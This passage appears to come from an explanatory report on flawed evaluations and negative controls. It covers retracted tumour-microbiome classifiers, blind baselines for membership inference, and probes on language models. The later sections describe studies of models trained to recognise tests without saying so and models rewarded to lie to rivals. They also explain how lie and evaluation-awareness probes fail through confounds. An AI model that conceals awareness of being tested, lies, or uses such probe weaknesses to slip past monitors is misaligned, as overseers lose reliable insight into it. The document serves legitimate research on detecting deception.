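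The check for human DNA may also have missed some affected genera beyond the 145 that Sepich-Poore and colleagues dropped. They found the contaminated genomes with an existing tool, and then developed a more sensitive one. In a smaller database that they had also used in 2020, the new tool found 229 contaminated genomes, while the old one had found 114.

### Retractions and later studies

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024. According to the notice, as quoted by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers examined both the criticism and the reply, and the affected conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed. Rob Knight, who led the study, later said through a spokesperson that the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*).

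By then, more than a dozen studies had reused the data, according to Gihawi and colleagues. One was a model of breast cancer survival that relied partly on a microbe from deep-sea vents. In December 2025, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted their 2022 study, which predicted prognosis and drug response from the tumour microbiome. They explain in *Retraction Note* (2025) that they reanalysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce the results. Another journal has published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenal cancer that used the same source.

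Ge and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, whose team had taken part in the first reanalysis, recounted the microbes in all 5,734 whole genomes then available from TCGA, covering 25 cancer types. They found that half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high, and that the top 5% were more than 9,000 times too high. They found no evidence of a microbial community in any of the cancers. Their method could still detect real infections. In cervical cancer, 50 of 64 tumour samples had more than 1,000 reads of human papillomavirus, the main cause of the disease, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples. The study, whose final version appeared in September 2025 according to ecancer, did not train classifiers, so it does not show whether the few remaining reads can distinguish the cancers.

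Gihawi and colleagues tested that on independent data from 8,908 patients in England. These data had smaller technical differences between samples and needed no batch correction. Their classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.85, so the counts contained some information about the cancer type. But the median precision was 18%, and only the colorectal model, with a precision of 95%, was significantly better than always answering "no". This makes biological sense, because the bowel is full of bacteria.

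The dispute has narrowed to whether weaker signatures exist in other cancers. Ma, Su and colleagues compared the two sides' updated counts in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026). For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the starting dataset, a cancer's profile in one dataset was closer to the same cancer's profile in the other than to those of different cancers. They conclude that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing.

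The agreement makes it unlikely that one team's software created the patterns. However, most of the samples were the same in both datasets, so contamination from a hospital or laboratory would also appear in both. Detection of known microbes was also uneven. In both datasets, papillomavirus was reliably detected in head and neck cancers, but hepatitis B in liver cancer and *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can cause stomach cancer, in stomach tumours were not.

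## Baselines and controls that ought to fail

Tracing a suspicious score back to the raw data, as Gihawi and colleagues did, takes expert knowledge and access to the data. Negative controls usually take less work and don't require looking inside the model. They are tests on which a classifier should score at or near chance if the claimed explanation is right.

| Control | What the classifier lacks | Expected score |
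| --- | --- | --- |
| Label permutation | Any link between inputs and labels | Chance |
| Partial input | The part of the input that should carry the signal | Chance, unless the rest is legitimately informative |
| Implausible target | Any sensible reason for the input to reveal the label | Close to chance |
| Control task | Labels with any linguistic meaning | Low, unless the classifier can memorise |
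| Blind classifier in membership inference | Access to the model under test | Chance |

### Shuffled labels

In label permutation, researchers shuffle the labels among the cases and rerun the whole procedure. The base rate stays the same, but the inputs are now unrelated to the labels, so the AUROC should average 0.5. A single run can score well above or below that by chance, so researchers repeat the shuffle many times. If b of m shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). For example, if none of 999 shuffled runs scores that high, the p-value is 0.001.

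A high average score on shuffled labels means the procedure produces good scores even without real signal. In the textbook example of selecting features from pure noise, the selection step would find another 100 features that happen to match the shuffled labels, and the estimated error would again be about 3%. But the shuffle has to come before the selection. If researchers select the features first and then shuffle, those features no longer match the labels, the error rises to about 50%, and the fault goes unnoticed.

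A label-shuffling test also has to shuffle the right units. Suppose each patient contributed 20 scans and a random split put some in the training set and some in the test set. If labels are shuffled by patient, each patient's scans still share a label, so recognising the patient still helps and the score stays high, which exposes the leak. Shuffling scan by scan hides the leak because it gives one patient's scans different labels, and the score falls to chance. For the same reason, copies of a case should all get the same new label.

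A chance score on shuffled labels does not rule out confounds or target leakage. A column that records who was on a ventilator predicts intensive care only through its link to the real labels, and shuffling breaks that link. A tiny p-value from comparing the real score with the shuffled scores is evidence only that inputs and labels are related, and a confound can produce that relation.

If researchers have recorded the suspected confound, they can shuffle labels only among samples that share the same value of it. In the earlier example with two hospitals, 90% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B would still be labeled positive. A classifier that used both the hospital and the genuine sign of disease would drop only from an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.90, the score achievable from the hospital alone.

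### Partial inputs

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from another sentence, called the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the hypothesis "Nobody is making music" contradicts the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage". A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time if the three classes are equally common.

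In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise, correctly labeled about 67% of cases in SNLI, a standard dataset, and 53% in MultiNLI, a more varied one. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and they often used a negation such as "nobody" to produce a contradiction.

A high score from a partial input shows that a classifier can solve much of the dataset without doing the task, but not that a classifier given the full input does so. Suppose one classifier scores 67% from the hypothesis alone and another scores 90% from both sentences. The first gets 33% of cases wrong and the second gets 10% wrong, so the second must be right on at least 23 of every 33 cases that the first gets wrong, or about 70%. Scoring the second classifier directly on those cases is more informative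 than comparing the two averages.

A chance score rules out shortcuts only in the part of the input that the researchers tested. In language inference, a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words is more likely to follow from it, but a test on either sentence alone would miss this overlap. Partial inputs can also be legitimately informative, so someone has to judge whether the clue belongs to the task. The fake-news audit covered later includes a similar test, in which the classifier is given only an article's metadata.

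For images, researchers can black out the region that should contain the evidence. Maguolo and Nanni did this in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020). They covered the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on the rest. The results were similar to those with complete images, so the borders alone were enough to tell the sources apart.

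The mask should have the same shape in every image, because a mask that follows the outline of a tumour reveals the tumour's size. Even if a classifier scores at chance on the borders, the covered region may contain artefacts of its own, since some processing affects every pixel. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), a network could identify which blur filter the researchers had applied to an X-ray, with an AUROC of 0.98 in the easiest version of the task and 0.73 in the hardest.

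### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Another control keeps the inputs but replaces the label with a real property of the patients that the inputs should not predict. Unlike a shuffled label, this property can be related to the hospital, the scanner or the year, so this control can detect confounds that label permutation misses.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. ZME Science gives the accuracy as 63% for beans and 73% for beer, but the study reports these figures as AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.73. Unlike an accuracy of 73%, an AUROC of 0.73 is above chance however many of the patients drink beer.

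The networks seem to have relied partly on differences between clinical sites and X-ray equipment. In a separate study, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed between clinical centres, so a network that recognised the centre could use it as a shortcut to predict outcomes. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* adds that a network could learn the year an X-ray was taken. Removing such clues helped only slightly, because the networks then learned others.

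Some of the signal may have been anatomical. Age, sex and weight affect both knees and drinking habits, so a network could predict beer drinking slightly better than chance even from images without artefacts. The result is therefore a rough guide to the score that almost any patient trait might reach in this collection, rather than a measure of artefacts alone. An AUROC of 0.70 for a supposedly new sign of disease would be unimpressive by comparison, but 0.99 would need further explanation.

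### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe could learn to predict each word's part of speech by memorising, for example, that "dog" is usually a noun, so its success isn't enough to show that the model represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled 17. These labels have no linguistic meaning, but a probe can still beat chance on new sentences by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

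A linear probe and a small neural network trained on representations from the early language model ELMo were both about 97% accurate at identifying parts of speech. On the control task, which gave each word an arbitrary label, the linear probe was about 71% accurate and the network about 93%. The network's 97% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

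A high control score shows only that this probe would have done well whether or not the model has the property. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still be detecting something that tends to accompany the label.

### Membership inference without the model

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Authors could use it to show that a company trained on their work, and researchers could use it to detect contaminated benchmarks. Most methods, known as attacks, rely on a model's tendency to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on.

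To evaluate an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). If a coin flip had decided which texts to include, a text's content would be unrelated to its membership. A blind classifier, which reads the text but never queries the model, would then have an AUROC of 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a split that isn't random. If every member and no non-member began with the words "The quick, brown fox jumps", a blind classifier could be nearly perfect even if the model had memorised nothing.

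Developers rarely publish a random sample of the texts they left out of training, so researchers have usually collected non-members afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets, and blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all of them. The table shows six of the datasets. For the first five, the score is the share of members found when the threshold wrongly flags 5% (WikiMIA) or 1% (the others) of non-members.

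| Dataset | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI image captions | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA (AUROC) | 0.880 | 0.914 |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Just checking whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. A classifier that used only which words occur in the text identified 94.7%.

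Other differences were harder to foresee. The books in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by publication date, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces, for example by changing a file extension from .htm to .html. In LAION-MI, a translation program had produced the non-members' English captions, so stray Russian letters were a sign of membership.

An attack can pick up such differences through the model. A model trained in 2022 assigns a low probability to many sentences about events in 2023, whether or not it has memorised any of the older texts. The attack then separates older texts from newer ones, and the evaluation counts this as detecting members.

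Comparing blind classifiers with attacks is slightly unfair, because the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, while many attacks only apply a threshold to a number from the model. Some of the margins are also tiny. On BookMIA, the blind classifier also benefited from leakage, since passages by one author could be in both its training and test data. When Das and colleagues kept each author's passages in only one of the two sets, its AUROC fell to 0.803, below the attack's 0.880. The evaluation is still discredited, because 0.803 is far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

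### Blind tests on audio and images

The problem is at least as severe outside text. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, used the official training and test splits of eight audio datasets as members and non-members. Their blind classifier used acoustic features such as pitch, loudness and frequency spectrum. These are some of the AUROCs for Audio Flamingo 3, one of the two models they attacked:

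| Dataset | Attack | Blind, acoustic features only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 0.998 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.987 |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.789 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.520 |
| Clotho | 0.524 | 0.482 |

On LibriSpeech, metadata such as duration, file size and word count separated the two sets perfectly, and the attack's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the acoustic classifier. On GigaSpeech, the attack did better than the blind classifier. This advantage could reflect memorisation, or the model may respond to differences between the splits that these simple features miss.

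Dong and colleagues also ran the attack on pairs of datasets that the model had trained on. Every recording was a member, so the datasets in each pair did not differ in membership, yet the attack separated some pairs with an AUROC of 1.0.

They then used partial inputs to study what the models memorise, on four datasets they considered relatively clean. On VoxPopuli, replacing the audio with silence lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.620 to 0.521, and replacing it with the same words in a synthetic voice lowered it to 0.484. They conclude that the models memorise the combination of a voice and its words.

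That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The acoustic classifier scored 0.667 on VoxPopuli, so the dataset was not clean, and replacing the audio removes any differences in recording conditions along with the voice. The attack would therefore have dropped to chance whether it relied on memorisation or on recording conditions. Its scores were only weakly correlated with the blind classifier's on this dataset (0.07), which is some evidence for memorisation. But on SPGISpeech and Clotho, where the blind classifier was near chance, there was almost no signal to explain.

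*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that a classifier using simple visual features had an AUROC of 0.991 on a dataset of Flickr photographs, compared with 0.942 for the best attack. On LAION-MI, the classifier found 1.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is about chance, and the paper describes that dataset as mostly unaffected. But Das and colleagues had found 8.9% of its members from the captions, so a chance-level score from a blind classifier is evidence only about the features it could use.

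### A bad test does not mean there is no signal

A strong blind baseline shows that a test of membership inference is flawed, but it doesn't show that the attack fails. If members and non-members are easy to tell apart without the model, an attack can score well whether the model has memorised a lot or nothing. The same applies to the other controls: a model may understand how two sentences are related even if the hypothesis alone gives the answer away. Researchers need a better test to find out whether there is a signal.

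Wang and colleagues built a membership-inference test set using models whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a copy of the model saved partway through training and used texts from before that point as members and later ones as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets should differ only by chance. Blind classifiers, which use the texts but not the model, had AUROCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters were also close to the chance level of 0.5, at 0.487 to 0.513.

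Stronger attacks detect a real but weak signal. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained thousands of models on random halves of a text collection. For each text, the attack compares the target model's loss (how poorly it predicts the text) with the losses of 128 other models, only some of which trained on that text. With one pass through the training data, the AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on model size. In another test, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model trained on half as many texts but saw each one twice. The attack needs far too much compute for most uses.

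The signal also depends on the kind of text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind word-based classifier averaged 0.50, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the five best attacks averaged 0.97 against the largest model. The blind classifier was near chance there too, so memorisation is a plausible explanation, although a test based on word counts can't exclude subtler differences.

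Shi and colleagues then dropped the matching. On one collection of mathematical web pages, this raised one attack's AUROC by 0.42 and lowered another's by 0.31, so a mismatch can hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

When no matched non-members exist, a blind classifier can sometimes help correct the score. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, use one to estimate π, the probability that a text is a member given its content. They then weight each non-member by

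π / (1 − π).

A non-member that looks like a member, with π = 0.8, gets a weight of 4, and one with π = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted non-members then resemble the members as a group.

To check the method, they trained a small model further on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the attack's AUROC was above 0.95. The correction lowered it to about 0.6, close to the score with held-out Biden titles as non-members. So the attack picked up some real signal, but most of its apparent performance came from the change of administration. In a test on Pythia, the correction removed nearly all of the signal for arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central texts.

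This correction works only if some non-members resemble each kind of member. On LibriSpeech, where the blind AUROC is 0.998, the two groups overlap so little that there is almost nothing to reweight. In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) instead extrapolate from the available non-members to the missing ones. They estimate the error by testing the method on non-members whose scores they know, then lower their estimate of the privacy leak accordingly. The result still depends on the error growing the same way outside the range they can check.

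### What it would take to prove membership

Even a well-matched test gives only an average over many texts. An author who accuses a company of training on a particular book needs the attack's false positive rate for that book, which is how often the attack would flag it on models trained without it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require retraining the model without the book, and outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure.

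Testing the attack on other unseen texts doesn't solve this, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a model trained without a certain text has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, but always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A rule that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, even though it is 50% for the text in question.

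Real substitutes have problems too. Texts written after the training data differ from it in date, as in WikiMIA. Unpublished drafts of the same article seem like a better match, but a model that never saw the published article may have trained on pages that quote it. The model would then assign the published wording a higher probability than that of the drafts.

Zhang and colleagues accept some other evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce long passages word for word. They also propose that authors create the non-members themselves by making a random choice before publishing. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If it later suspects that a model was trained on an article, it ranks all one billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model was not trained on the article or any copy of its number, the real number is no more likely than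 any other to have a low loss, so its chance of being among the 1,000 with the lowest loss is at most one in a million.

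## What probes on language models detect

Control tasks can show that a probe has not simply memorised its labels, but they don't show which of several related properties it detects. This matters because researchers hope to use probes to learn things a language model's text may not reveal, such as whether the model is lying or has noticed that it is being tested.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own activation at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers train a probe in three steps:

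1. They collect texts of two kinds, for example 1,000 test questions and 1,000 ordinary requests.
2. They run the model on each text and save the activation h at one layer and one token, often the last.
3. They fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for one class and low for the other. The language model itself does not change.

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the weights. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two classes' average activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an early study of whether models can tell that they are being tested, used this method at each of a model's 80 layers. It compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or special tokens. These baselines can rule out chance and prompt length as explanations for a probe's accuracy, but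 test questions and ordinary requests differ in many other ways.

By Cover's theorem, a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers per text has more than enough dimensions to separate 2,000 training texts, so only its score on held-out texts is informative. If the held-out texts come from the same sources as the training texts, any consistent difference in topic, layout or tone between the classes can make that score nearly perfect.

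A simple model shows what happens when two properties always occur together. Suppose each activation is c·u + f·v plus noise. Here c is +1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, f is +1 for a benchmark format and −1 for a casual one, and u and v are perpendicular directions. If every test in the training data has a benchmark format, c always equals f, and the difference between the class averages is 2(u + v). The probe's output for a new text is then proportional to

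c|u|² + f|v|².

If v is longer than u, the format determines the output whenever the two properties conflict. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses the same kind of model in an experiment described below.

In a crossed design, researchers train the probe on equal numbers of all four combinations of the two properties. The format then cancels out of the difference between the class averages, leaving 2u. Researchers can also test a finished probe on an anti-correlated set, which contains only cases where the two properties disagree.

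| Test cases | Accuracy of a probe that reads context | Accuracy of a probe that reads format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two properties always agree | 100% | 100% |
| All four combinations, equally common | 100% | 50% |
| The two properties always disagree | 100% | 0% |

Matching, by contrast, needs existing cases in which the properties come apart. With text, researchers can often create the missing combinations by rewriting prompts.

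### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually train probes for it on benchmark questions and real user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova (2026) separated format from whether the text was a test in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark questions came from three standard test collections, and the real requests were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with AI assistants. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote some of these requests as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions with four options. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

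The standard probe trained only on benchmark-style tests and casual requests, 1,076 of each, matched for length. The crossed probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
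| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels depended almost entirely on format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so DeepSeek-V3's writing style does not explain the result. Answers accidentally included in the rewritten items do not explain it either, because removing them raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

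The crossed probe's success is less convincing. Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same pool, in which every ordinary request came from ShareGPT and every test came from somewhere else, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter. The casual tests are also a weak stand-in for real ones, because the first line of a dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The probe still labelled 100% of them correctly, which suggests that it recognised their source. The study used only one model and only linear probes.

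Whether the 94.5% are errors is also debatable. A request rewritten as a four-option question looks like an exam, and the model may well have taken it for one. The labels can't show whether it did, because they record only where each prompt came from.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) reused Devbunova's prompts but asked the models themselves to classify them. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, but no model exceeded 0.622 on the crossed prompts. The team also trained probes on a different set of questions and tested them on rewritten versions. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even for a model whose own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, regardless of format. However, the rewrites preserved the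 questions' meaning, so a probe that detected their topic would also have scored well. Scoring probes on the crossed prompts would have been a more direct test.

Another way to keep format out of the training data is to use pairs of prompts that differ only in a statement such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built probes from 16 such pairs for six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). At each model's best layer, the probe separated real user conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. The conversations and the benchmark still differ in format and topic, so either difference could explain the score.

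Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's output with how clearly the model said it was being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probes, because at least 93.9% of the models' responses showed no sign of awareness, so there was little variation to correlate with. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made several models talk more about being tested, so the direction has some connection with the concept.

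None of these studies had a label for what the model recognised in each prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model added the sign for 99.7% of questions from one exam-style benchmark and 14.8% of real user prompts. The rate fell below 1% on every dataset where the researchers told the model that it was not being evaluated.

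They then tried to predict the sign with ten probes built on the original model. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets and was near chance on two of them. A probe built from the 16 pairs had a median of 0.485, despite scoring 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems called BBH. But every BBH prompt in the study began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than the probe's.

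These results may understate what probes can do, since the extra training could have changed how the model represents tests. The section sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on exam-like questions and on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, although the original model's responses had sometimes included suspicions about the purpose of such requests.

### Perfect aliasing in truth probes

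Probes for truth have a similar problem, because models usually give the answer that is both true and expected. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
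| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train one probe on ally trials to predict the secret bit and another to predict the prescribed answer. Both receive the same activations with the same labels, so they are the same probe. Jayabahu calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on every training case. Even a score of 100% on cases where the labels agree cannot show which one the probe has learned.

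Rival trials can separate them. On these trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, so using it as the label swaps the positive and negative cases. Each pair of trials that the probe ranked correctly now counts as wrong, and vice versa, while ties still count as half. If the probe's AUROC for the secret bit is A, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is therefore 1 − A.

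A probe with an AUROC near zero for truth then has an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer, so the low score does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu demonstrated this by also training probes on both ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label. The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit, measured at the final layer on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

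| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials only | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

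The first row averages three training runs. In the last two rows, the models had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, so about half of those answers were wrong by chance. The probes trained on allies in these models happened to follow the truth, which shows that aliasing does not determine whether a probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer.

The comparison is uneven because the mixed probes trained on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. More ally trials would not have made the labels differ, but they might have changed which property the probe followed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the secret bit was still readable. The mixed probe can't have computed the bit as a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's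 identity, because no such sum gives the right bit in all four rows of the game.

Two probes can give conflicting results on the same trials after passing the same check. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions to lie to rivals, then trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and a second under the instruction being tested. For one instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080. Someone who saw only the 0.080 might conclude that the instruction had changed how the model represents the truth.

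The 1.000 scores may show only that the probe can read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Mixed probes on Gemma 2 9B then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But the model may not use the information that a probe can read. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

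Even when researchers separate the labels, a probe does not always detect the property they want. Lu studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, which usually coincides with whether the model judges it correct. Four models answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged their own answers in a separate step. Lu compared wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed with right answers that it confidently rejected.

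Probes trained on correct and incorrect answers from one subject ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the correct ones in all eight tests on the other subject, so their AUROCs for detecting correctness were between 0.126 and 0.433. Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement from the four combinations of the two. The self-judgement direction carried over to the other subject in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 every time.

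The difference from the secret-bit game makes sense because the game's prompt contained the truth, whereas in Lu's experiment a model that confidently endorses a wrong answer may contain no usable sign that the answer is wrong. If there is no such sign, no choice of training data could help a probe find one. The results cover only linear methods and models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Lie probes under role-play

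A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, but it is hard to say what a language model believes while it plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines lies relative to what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model is lying when it plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round. One could object that a probe which follows the character's beliefs is working correctly. The researchers chose their definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false information either way.

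The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. Each question has a true answer that the model gave as a normal assistant and a false one that it gave in character. The system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) reveals the label in this setup, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

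Three further test sets made truth run against a property that usually accompanies it:

- For likelihood, the prompt contained wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which made the false answer the more probable continuation.
- For persona belief, the model played a character who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not express it.
- For compliance, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

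The table gives AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. It covers eight earlier probes, plus a version of the first that the researchers adapted to chats.

| What the probe was trained to tell apart | Own prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, placed in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
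| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and false replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
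| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column but fail at least one of the other tests. The most striking results are on the compliance set, where the false answer is always the compliant one. An AUROC of 0.032 for truth on that set is therefore an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance, by the same arithmetic as in the secret-bit game. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe did well on the compliance set but ranked the answers backwards on two of the other tests.

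The new probe is linear and trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical elements. Some of its training cases are plain statements, some are negated, and some follow an instruction to give the wrong answer. In the last group, the false answer complies with the instruction and is also more likely, so the probe can't use compliance or likelihood as a substitute for truth across the training set.

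The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to break those links. The role-play scores, which stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models, are better evidence because the probe never trained on those characters. Unknown confounds are still likely. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three special test sets but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with the shared character prompt, so something other than those three properties must have caused the low score.

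### The influence of the training prompt

Several of the probes in the table were trained on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The same response text, such as "The blue whale is the", follows both instructions, so the label records which instruction the model received.

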